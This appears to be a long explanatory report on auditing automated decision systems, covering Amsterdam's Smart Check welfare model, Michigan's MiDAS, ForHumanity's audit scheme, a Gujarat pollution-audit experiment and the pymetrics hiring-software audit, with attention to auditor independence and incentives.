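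The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, or changing how much each past case counted. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the cases that hadn't, they did the opposite. As a result, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

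### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. Flagged applicants could now face a real investigation, although staff still made the final decision on benefits.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

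The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It states that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

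"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. As an invented example, suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants. A 22% gap would then mean wrongly flagging about 132 women and 108 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. But the city had required that the model not discriminate, and it couldn't show that the model met this requirement.

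Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, though its own staff did much of the work, which is hard to price. Michigan's refunds and settlement came to about $41 million.

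Stopping the pilot didn't make welfare screening fair. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

### What an earlier audit could have found

These two cases can't show how much harm early checks prevent in general, because they differ in much more than timing. MiDAS imposed penalties, while Smart Check only suggested whom to investigate. Michigan was short of money and handled tens of thousands of cases, whereas Amsterdam ran a small trial soon after a national scandal. Both cases are also well known because something went wrong, and systems that pass their checks and then work well get less press coverage. It is more useful to ask when somebody could first have found each fault.

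In Michigan, an auditor could have found most of the faults before launch. Comparing the software's rules with the law would have shown that it treated an unanswered letter as proof of intent. Testing it with a few made-up claimants, like the woman who lost her job halfway through the quarter, would have shown that it averaged wages. The auditor could also have run the system on old claims and asked an investigator to recheck 20 of its fraud findings. At an error rate of 85%, about 17 would have been wrong. Showing the notices to some claimants would also have been worthwhile, since the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud.

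The state auditor eventually reviewed the system. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in February 2016 the auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. By then the agency had stopped making automated findings.

An earlier audit would have helped only if its criteria covered false accusations and the agency had to act on the result. Requiring a human to approve each finding would probably not have been enough, since the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in which investigators had taken part.

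An outside auditor who had looked at the training data and at more groups of people could have raised two problems before Amsterdam's pilot began. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. Even before the reweighting, the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the reweighting widened that gap.

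Amsterdam had tested for this kind of bias and thought it had fixed the problem, but the bias reversed in the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports couldn't fully explain why. Tests on past data depend on who applied in those years and whom staff chose to investigate, both of which can change. A live pilot uses current applicants and staff, but it exposes people to the system's mistakes. The city could instead have repeated its consequence-free test, running the corrected model on 2023 applications and having experts check the flags before anyone acted on them. If the reversal came from a change in the applicants, this test would probably have revealed it without subjecting anyone to a needless investigation.

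### How independent were Amsterdam's checks?

No independent auditor appears to have examined Smart Check before the pilot. The city's own analysts ran the bias tests. The project was approved by the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, which the city was paying. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it chose cases better than staff did. The pilot did not support either claim with any confidence, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists both as advantages.

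The clearest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project. The council and de Zwart were more independent than the city's analysts, but neither could block the pilot.

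The journalists came closest to an independent audit. They chose their own tests and published their methods, but did most of this work after the pilot. Privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could in theory have supplied false numbers, although it saw no sign of this. It was more concerned that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

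Amsterdam's municipal audit office reviewed the city's controls on algorithms in 2023 and examined three algorithms in detail. The city's reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), doesn't name the three, so it doesn't show whether Smart Check was among them. The office recommended that the city's executive board itself make decisions about the fairness of algorithms, and the board agreed that high-risk algorithms would need its approval in future. That would make elected politicians answerable for the decision, but the city would still be approving its own systems.

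## ForHumanity's scheme: auditors who stand in for the public

Few welfare applicants in Amsterdam could have judged Smart Check, even if they had seen its code, and the council that represented them could only object. ForHumanity, an American nonprofit that Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, wants professional auditors to judge such systems on the public's behalf. Investors similarly expect an accountant to have checked a company's books, so they don't count the stock in its warehouses themselves.

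Carrier's scheme, Independent Audit of AI Systems, would do the same for anyone an algorithm affects. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) calls the auditing firm "a proxy for the public". That is an ambitious description of a firm that the auditee pays, and many of the scheme's rules are meant to make it accurate.

### The parts of the scheme

The scheme starts with the audit criteria. According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, anyone can join ForHumanity, read the drafts and comment on them word by word. In *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, Carrier (2019) described a moderator who then looks for consensus, proposes a rule to the community and records any dissent, before ForHumanity's board makes the final decision. ForHumanity hopes that a government will then approve the finished criteria.

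Every criterion must have a yes-or-no answer. A "shall" criterion is compulsory. A company can meet a "should" criterion by following the recommendation or by recording why it accepts the risk of not following it. For a "may" criterion, it only has to document its choice and the pros and cons. An auditor can't certify a company as partly compliant. ForHumanity argues that vague criteria would make auditors more likely to presume non-compliance, since they are liable for their reports.

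The criteria also vary with local law. ForHumanity supports gender equality, for example, but according to the manual, it will leave this principle out of its criteria in countries that don't share it.

Would-be auditors take ForHumanity's online courses, which have short quizzes with a pass mark of 70%, and then sit a supervised closed-book exam. Auditors work for firms called certification bodies, which need a licence from ForHumanity and, where the country requires it, accreditation from a national body. ForHumanity can choose audit reports and working papers to inspect. A government can also register auditors itself, an approach that American state lawmakers took up in 2026.

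A firm that helps a company prepare for an audit may not also be its auditor. *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (Carrier, 2021) stated this ban without a time limit, but the licence terms in the manual apply it within a 12-month period. A consultancy could apparently design a bank's controls, wait a year and then certify them. The licence terms also bar auditors and advisers from referring clients to each other too often.

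The audited company needs its own ethics committee, with members trained to notice when a technical decision is also a moral one, such as how much error to tolerate. Members have to support the company's moral framework even where they disagree with parts of it, so the committee is better suited to applying the company's values than to challenging them. If a committee is impractical, one senior officer can take over its duties, and the certification report should then note the added risk. The manual also says that committees have limits, since one person can dominate them.

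In 2019, Carrier expected ForHumanity to rely on donations and on fees from companies that passed an audit and wanted to display a logo. He contrasted this with credit rating agencies, which take money from the companies they rate, but ForHumanity too would have earned more if more companies passed. By 2023, it was instead selling licences to auditors, advisers, software suppliers and commercial teachers, and charging individuals for certification. Every licensee gets the same terms, which leaves less room for favouritism, but ForHumanity still depends partly on fees from the firms it is supposed to discipline. Those firms in turn depend on the companies they audit, an arrangement that led pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat to file false reports.

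### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a British bank wants a certificate for software that decides who gets a loan. It might first pay an adviser to help it set up the necessary committees and write the procedures. It then signs a contract with a certification body. The contract defines the "target of evaluation", the exact system under audit. The bank provides a diagram showing where personal data enters the system, where it goes and where the process ends, and justifies leaving out any connected system.

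The manual forbids the bank to define the target in a way that could mislead outsiders, including the people whose data the system uses. But the bank still chooses the target, so if it is worried about its debt collection software, it can seek a certificate for the loan software alone.

The auditor's plan lists the expected evidence, the tests and any access to the bank's network. Each criterion specifies a type of evidence, and the auditor may ask for more but not less. A general policy that promises fairness doesn't show that staff follow it. The auditor might read contracts, logs and old correspondence, watch staff restore data from a backup, or inspect network traffic to see whether it is encrypted.

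One criterion in ForHumanity's scheme for UK data protection law concerns suppliers. If another company (the "Processor") provides the bank's scoring model, the bank must have written proof that "the AAA System component, from the Processor, is certified separately and independently" through one of ForHumanity's schemes. "AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous. The criterion works well as a pass-or-fail rule because the supplier either has the certificate or doesn't. It is also sensible, because a bank can't easily find a fault inside another company's model. But it brings ForHumanity extra business, and a bank with a good model could fail because its supplier never joined the scheme.

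At a closing meeting, the bank receives either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. It also gets a private report, and local law determines what goes into the public version. This is weaker than Carrier's 2019 plan, under which a company that didn't correct its shortcomings would fail publicly. He called this public failure crucial to protecting people from dangerous AI.

The certificate normally lasts 12 months, and a significant change to the system requires an updated one. The auditor can choose whether to withdraw it after fraud, a data breach or a successful lawsuit about the system. The bank can start using the software before the audit unless a law forbids it. ForHumanity wants governments to make audits compulsory. Until they do, the scheme will stop a bad system before release only if the company volunteers for an early audit and acts on the result.

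### The model: financial auditing

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has been the main writer of American accounting rules since 1973. Listed companies must follow its rules, so investors can compare companies' accounts. Outside auditors check the accounts, and investors can sue an auditor who approves false ones. Carrier wants to reproduce this system for AI.

Enron had all of these protections and still deceived its investors. In Communications of the ACM, Carrier reports that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen would have risked more than twice its audit fee by challenging the accounts. It also advised on some of the arrangements it then had to audit.

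Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June, a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm soon gave up auditing listed companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen had faced the threat of investor lawsuits all along, but that hadn't kept it honest.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bans auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It also limits lead audit partners to five years in a row with the same company, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. ForHumanity copied the idea of independence into its licences, and its ban on selling other services is broader than the Act's.

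| | Audit of a US listed company | ForHumanity's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FASB, with the backing of the stock market regulator | ForHumanity's volunteers and board, who seek government approval |
| How the rule writer earns money | Mainly a compulsory fee on listed companies | Licence fees, certification fees and donations |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The auditee |
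| Other services to the auditee | Some banned, others allowed if the committee approves | Banned |
| Who inspects the auditor | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | ForHumanity and national accreditation bodies |
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes | Only if a law requires it |

Carrier describes the failures behind Enron as "now rectified", which is an overstatement, since companies still pay their auditors. He also points to the 99.99% of audits that are unlike Enron's. That figure is rhetorical, and the absence of a scandal is weak evidence that an audit was good, because an audit that misses a fraud looks like a good one until somebody discovers the fraud.

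The comparison is weakest on liability. The manual makes the auditor liable for false claims of compliance and describes the audit as a three-party contract made partly on the public's behalf. But a nonprofit can't give the public a right to sue by writing it into a manual. A rejected loan applicant who never signed the contract would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty.

Carrier recognises other differences between financial and AI audits. He writes that an accountant trained in the 1970s would still find much of what they learned useful, whereas an AI auditor's expertise will date quickly. He also expects AI audits to need teams, because few people will master all of law, ethics and cybersecurity.

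### Turning values into pass-or-fail rules

An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank, but an auditor has no similar source to confirm that a model is fair. Amsterdam's four measures of bias gave conflicting results even about which group its model treated worse. An auditor could easily have checked whether the gap on one of them was below two percentage points, but it would have been hard to justify choosing that measure and that limit.

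In 2019, Carrier proposed leaving such grey areas out of the audit, breaking them into smaller yes-or-no questions, or requiring disclosure. With disclosure, he wrote, "at least the public can choose which shade of gray they prefer". This might help somebody choosing between two banks, but not a welfare applicant, who can't choose another city's algorithm.

The manual's criteria therefore deal largely with how a company makes decisions. The company must gather the arguments on each side, present them fairly to whoever decides, record the debate and show that it carried out the decision. These requirements can be useful. If Michigan's officials had had to record why an unanswered questionnaire proved intent to defraud, somebody might have noticed that it didn't. But Amsterdam debated its measure of bias at length and could probably have met such criteria before its pilot, and its model was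 still biased in the pilot. Many readers would have taken a pass to mean that the system was fair, when it would have shown only that the city had thought about fairness.

Even a simple verdict in a financial audit can rest on a lot of professional judgement, because financial auditing doesn't depend on yes-or-no rules. Accountants judge whether a lender has set aside enough for bad loans, for example, and reasonable accountants can disagree. They can also give a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem, although the American stock market regulator generally won't accept one in a listed company's annual report. ForHumanity's auditors also need judgement, since they have to decide whether evidence is "sufficient", but somebody who sees only the certificate can't tell which decisions were close.

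### Who authorised the drafters?

ForHumanity had about 300 contributors in 2021 and claims more than 3,200 in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). That is a lot for a standards project, and there are few barriers to joining. But the contributors are volunteers, and nobody chose them to represent loan applicants or benefit claimants, most of whom won't have the time to take part or know that the project exists.

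The manual also allows auditors and the companies they audit to appeal to ForHumanity's executives to change or suspend a criterion. The executives must consider the best interest of humanity, but also what minimises the auditor's own risk. The manual provides no such appeal for people affected by the system, though they can comment on drafts or take their concerns to a regulator.

Carrier criticizes how FASB began. A committee of seven white men, all chosen by one man, designed it, and Carrier thinks the committee was mainly trying to keep control of accounting standards within the private sector. ForHumanity is more open than that. But a public regulator backs FASB's rules, while ForHumanity's have no comparable authority until a government approves them.

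ForHumanity accepts this, and says that elected legislatures or bodies accountable to them should approve its criteria. That is a good answer in a democracy but a poor one for women in a country that denies them equality, where the auditor would stand in for a public whose interests the government had defined.

"Outsider Oversight", the 2022 comparison of audit systems by Deborah Raji and colleagues, offers an alternative that doesn't require one organisation to represent everybody. Journalists, academics and campaigners would choose their own targets. They would have legal protection against retaliation, and a national board would oversee auditors. Facebook showed the need for legal protection in 2021, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

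Outsiders like these could investigate the debt collection software that the bank left out of its audit. They have no client to please, though they still need funding and may have causes of their own. Their main weakness is that they usually can't examine a system until people are already using it. A law could give them earlier access, but companies would resist opening unreleased products to critics they hadn't chosen. It seems more practical to have an appointed auditor check the system before release and let outsiders test the auditor's conclusions afterwards.

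Manheim, Martin and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), are more concerned about standards going out of date. They argue that publishing ever more separate standards can do harm, because the standards will be inconsistent and AI will outgrow them. They propose a permanent board to keep revising audit methods, and they want auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the finished product.

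ForHumanity already revises its criteria, but a regulator that has approved them must also approve any changes, and companies then have until their next annual audit to adapt. A board with official powers might move faster and would have a clearer mandate. It would still need members who understand the most advanced AI, but many such people work for the companies being audited. Under the proposal, whoever appoints the board would therefore decide who speaks for the public.

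### What the scheme had achieved by 2026

ForHumanity has written many schemes but has much less to show in approvals or completed audits. Its *Projects* lists eleven privacy schemes, for places including Brazil, India and Bermuda, as well as schemes for the EU's AI Act, children's online safety and cybersecurity.

ForHumanity's best-documented attempt at government approval is in Britain. Its undated page *UK GDPR* says that it submitted version 2.6 of its data protection scheme to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and gives the status as "in progress". None of the first five schemes that the ICO approved was ForHumanity's. Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog approves certification scheme for legal services providers processing personal data* says they cover the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and children's privacy (two schemes), training providers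 and legal services. In July 2026, the A to H section of the ICO's register listed three approved schemes, none of them ForHumanity's.

There is also little evidence that anyone has used the scheme to certify an AI system. *AI Certification* (2021), a survey of certification programmes, listed ForHumanity's audit as still under development. Five years later, the organisation's main pages about its schemes and certificates list no certified system. Some audits may have stayed private, as the manual allows, but a company that earned a certificate would normally want its customers to know.

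The certificates that ForHumanity does advertise are for people. In August 2025, for example, the founder of the hiring platform EmployJoy.ai announced that he had become a certified auditor and said the certification provided the expertise to make the platform fair (*Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation*, 2025). Customers could easily mistake his certificate for a certificate that the platform is fair, which would require an audit by somebody else.

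Part of the difficulty is probably commercial. Setting up committees and documenting every important decision is a lot of work for a certificate that no regulator requires. Companies that want a certificate also have a better-established alternative. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has accredited the standards organisation BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certificate covers how a company manages AI in general, so it doesn't establish that any particular system is accurate or fair.

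## An experiment on who pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat

ForHumanity bans its auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, but each company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar arrangement for pollution audits, with its own rules meant to keep auditors honest. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to measure how accurate the audits were and to test an alternative. Their study, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), is one of the few field experiments on auditors' incentives, and researchers who work on AI audits cite it.

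### How plants bought favourable reports

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could bar auditors who filed false reports.

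Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. In a longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the economists add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

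The readings were also suspicious. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit. Plants might have been spending just enough on pollution control to comply, so the economists sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same plants. 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just below the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

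### The reformed system

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The economists randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

In the reformed system, each plant had to use an auditor the economists assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a small profit. The colleges also re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

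Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit report. Including them mattered because roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file.

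### More accurate reports

The reform removed most of the gap between what auditors reported and what the colleges measured. Across all pollutants, the results were approximately:

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 23 percentage points, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 31 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But some false reporting continued. In the reformed system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

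The result held when the economists compared each audit firm's reports under the two systems, so better auditors volunteering for the reformed system doesn't explain it. Nine firms worked in both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants, so these firms were evidently able to report high pollution when they had a reason to.

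### Why only the dirtiest plants changed

More accurate reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Average pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread around their average), with a wide confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. The result depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. When the economists capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall was only 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

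Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. But *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that includes the four economists, describes the result as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error about twice that size. Most plants that were slightly over the limit seem to have carried on as before, while the worst polluters cut back. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since they made an honest audit a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution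 was above ten times the limit.

A second experiment, run alongside the first, also suggests that information has limited effects without penalties. The regulator more than doubled its inspections at a random selection of plants. According to preliminary results in the longer report, it issued many more citations to these plants but not significantly more of the costly penalties. Pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The difference between this estimate and the one for better audits could also be chance, so the experiments don't prove that better audits work better than more inspections.

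Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They valued the benefit using pollution charges from China and Colombia, and they concede in the longer report that the reform may have had no net benefit.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The economists introduced all the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. *Outsider Oversight* cites the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common fund pays for them, which attributes the combined effect of all the changes to just one of them.

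The parts of the reform probably depended on each other. If a central fund had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept choosing lenient ones. Random assignment without re-checks would have left auditors free to take bribes or skip the measurements. Re-checks alone would have been a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business.

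The best evidence on any single part of the reform concerns the bonuses. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but their start date wasn't random, so something else may have changed at the start of that year.

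Gujarat reformed its audit system statewide in 2015. J-PAL reports that plants still pay for their audits, but the price is now fixed and software assigns the auditors at random. 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment, attributes the experiment's influence partly to local conditions. Courts had long monitored pollution control in Gujarat, citizens had campaigned about it, and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system wasn't working. The same reform might be much harder to pass where industry is more satisfied with the existing system.

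### Auditors in other industries

Companies that buy goods from distant factories often send auditors to check whether the factories follow a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits, covering almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, or when the team had less experience or training. This wasn't an experiment, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways that affect the results. But the pattern is similar to Gujarat's, in a different industry and in many countries.

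*Outsider Oversight* reviews studies showing how customers put pressure on vehicle inspectors. Car owners were less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits.

The evidence is less clear on whether to replace auditors regularly. An auditor who knows a client well may become too friendly, but also understands the business better. Studies of financial auditing find only modest benefits from changing the partner in charge. Gujarat's three-year limit hadn't been enough, because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

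### How far the result carries over to AI

AI companies are in much the same position as Gujarat's plants were before the reform. Brundage and colleagues report that the organisations that assess AI companies are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from those companies. They list alternatives, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers, but don't recommend any of them yet. They cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few pieces of evidence on such arrangements. *Outsider Oversight* goes further and favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

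The case for taking the choice of auditor away from the developer seems fairly strong, because the same conflict of interest appears in many industries. Gujarat's whole package is much less certain to work for AI, because it relied on being able to check the auditors' work. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology, and compare the result with a legal limit.

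Some AI criteria can also be rechecked. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records, as long as the company had kept the version the first auditor tested. But Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies' claims about how well their safeguards work are often too vague to verify. If two auditors disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, there may be no measurement that settles who is right. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could then reward the first for correctly guessing the second's opinion.

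One response is to ask narrower questions. *Outsider Oversight* suggests that an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, also recommends precisely defined audits. Such audits are easier to re-check but, like any narrow audit, can miss problems outside their scope.

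Another difficulty is the shortage of AI auditors. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and more volunteered than it needed. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Two of the best-known nonprofits in the field are small: METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. These organisations also specialise, so a random draw could send experts on deceptive models to judge biological risks. If a regulator drew only from the right specialists, it might have one or two candidates and nobody left to re-check their work. Assigning unqualified auditors would not solve the problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* warns that they may approve more than their tests can justify.

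Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's books. Similarly, *Outsider Oversight* says that an auditor of AI systems may need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. A longer assignment would give the auditor that time, but it might also lead to the leniency that Short and colleagues found among returning auditors.

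A central fund wouldn't remove all of the developer's influence either. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need developers' cooperation to see future models, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism even if somebody else pays. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects auditors appointed by a public body to have fewer conflicts of interest, but it also expects delays and notes that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public body would. A law that assigns auditors to AI companies would therefore also need to give the auditors a right to the evidence. It would need penalties too, or developers might respond to accurate reports as most of Gujarat's plants did, by changing very little.

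Recent American proposals mostly let the developer choose its auditor. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, criticizes several of them for this, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. That would give assessors a reason to be accurate without needing a second team to re-measure everything. But insurance, like liability, would do little about harms that are unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit.

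## Hiring tools: the pymetrics audit and New York City's audit law

Federal regulators in the United States have used a numerical test for discrimination since 1978, so auditors of hiring software have a standard to measure against, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges could compare a chimney reading with a legal limit. Pymetrics, one of the first companies to open its hiring software to auditors, had promised to meet the federal test, and New York City later based a law on the same calculation.

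### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a screening test selects 400 of the men and 300 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The employer would have had to select at least 320 women to reach 0.8.

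The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study of audits under New York's law. Small samples are one reason for caution. If the test selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.75, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Investigators therefore also check whether a gap is statistically significant. At these selection rates, the gap is 4.7 standard errors wide with 1,000 applicants in each group, far above the usual cutoff of 1.96, but only about 0.5 with ten in each group.

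The rule can also miss large differences. If a test passes 96% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.94, yet the test rejects women two and a half times as often. A low ratio doesn't by itself make a practice illegal, but it can start an investigation, in which the employer may be able to show that the test serves a real business need.

### The audit of pymetrics

The start-up pymetrics sold employers a screening test of twelve online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, 50 to 100 of the client's best current employees played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like them. Before using a model on applicants, the company tested it on a "bias group" of past players whose race and gender it knew, typically more than 10,000 people. It promised not to release any model that broke the four-fifths rule.

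In 2020, pymetrics paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether it kept this promise. They audited the company's own pre-deployment test, but the product was already in use by then.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). A contract limited the audit to the four-fifths promise. Within that scope the team settled on five questions, which it did not reveal to pymetrics in advance, according to its final report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*:

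1. Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to the two gender and five racial categories that the EEOC uses?
2. Did the models use race or gender as an input?
3. Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying distorted data?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee put a biased model into use?
5. Did the way pymetrics prepared its data make the test misleading?

Pymetrics gave the team its source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and the last came from a complete project and included the data. The team also watched an employee train and release a model, to confirm that the company used the code it had supplied. The team had far more access than most outside auditors get, although pymetrics picked the samples and the team had to assume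 it was acting in good faith.

The team answered the first two questions by reading the code alone. The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models used neither demographic data nor obvious substitutes such as postal codes. For the third question, the team acted as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated data about current employees. Every attempt failed because the software either couldn't find a model that met the rule or removed the bias and produced one that did.

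Wilson and colleagues found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading the model anyway. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The team considered this reasonable protection, but they only studied the procedure and didn't try to get a bad model past the reviewers.

The last question concerned missing scores from players who skipped a game or lost their connection. For each missing score, pymetrics substituted the median score of all players. This could distort the bias test, because some groups had more missing scores than others and the groups played differently. The team filled the gaps using several other methods and recalculated the ratios. The model still met the four-fifths rule, even when it accepted only the top 20% of players.

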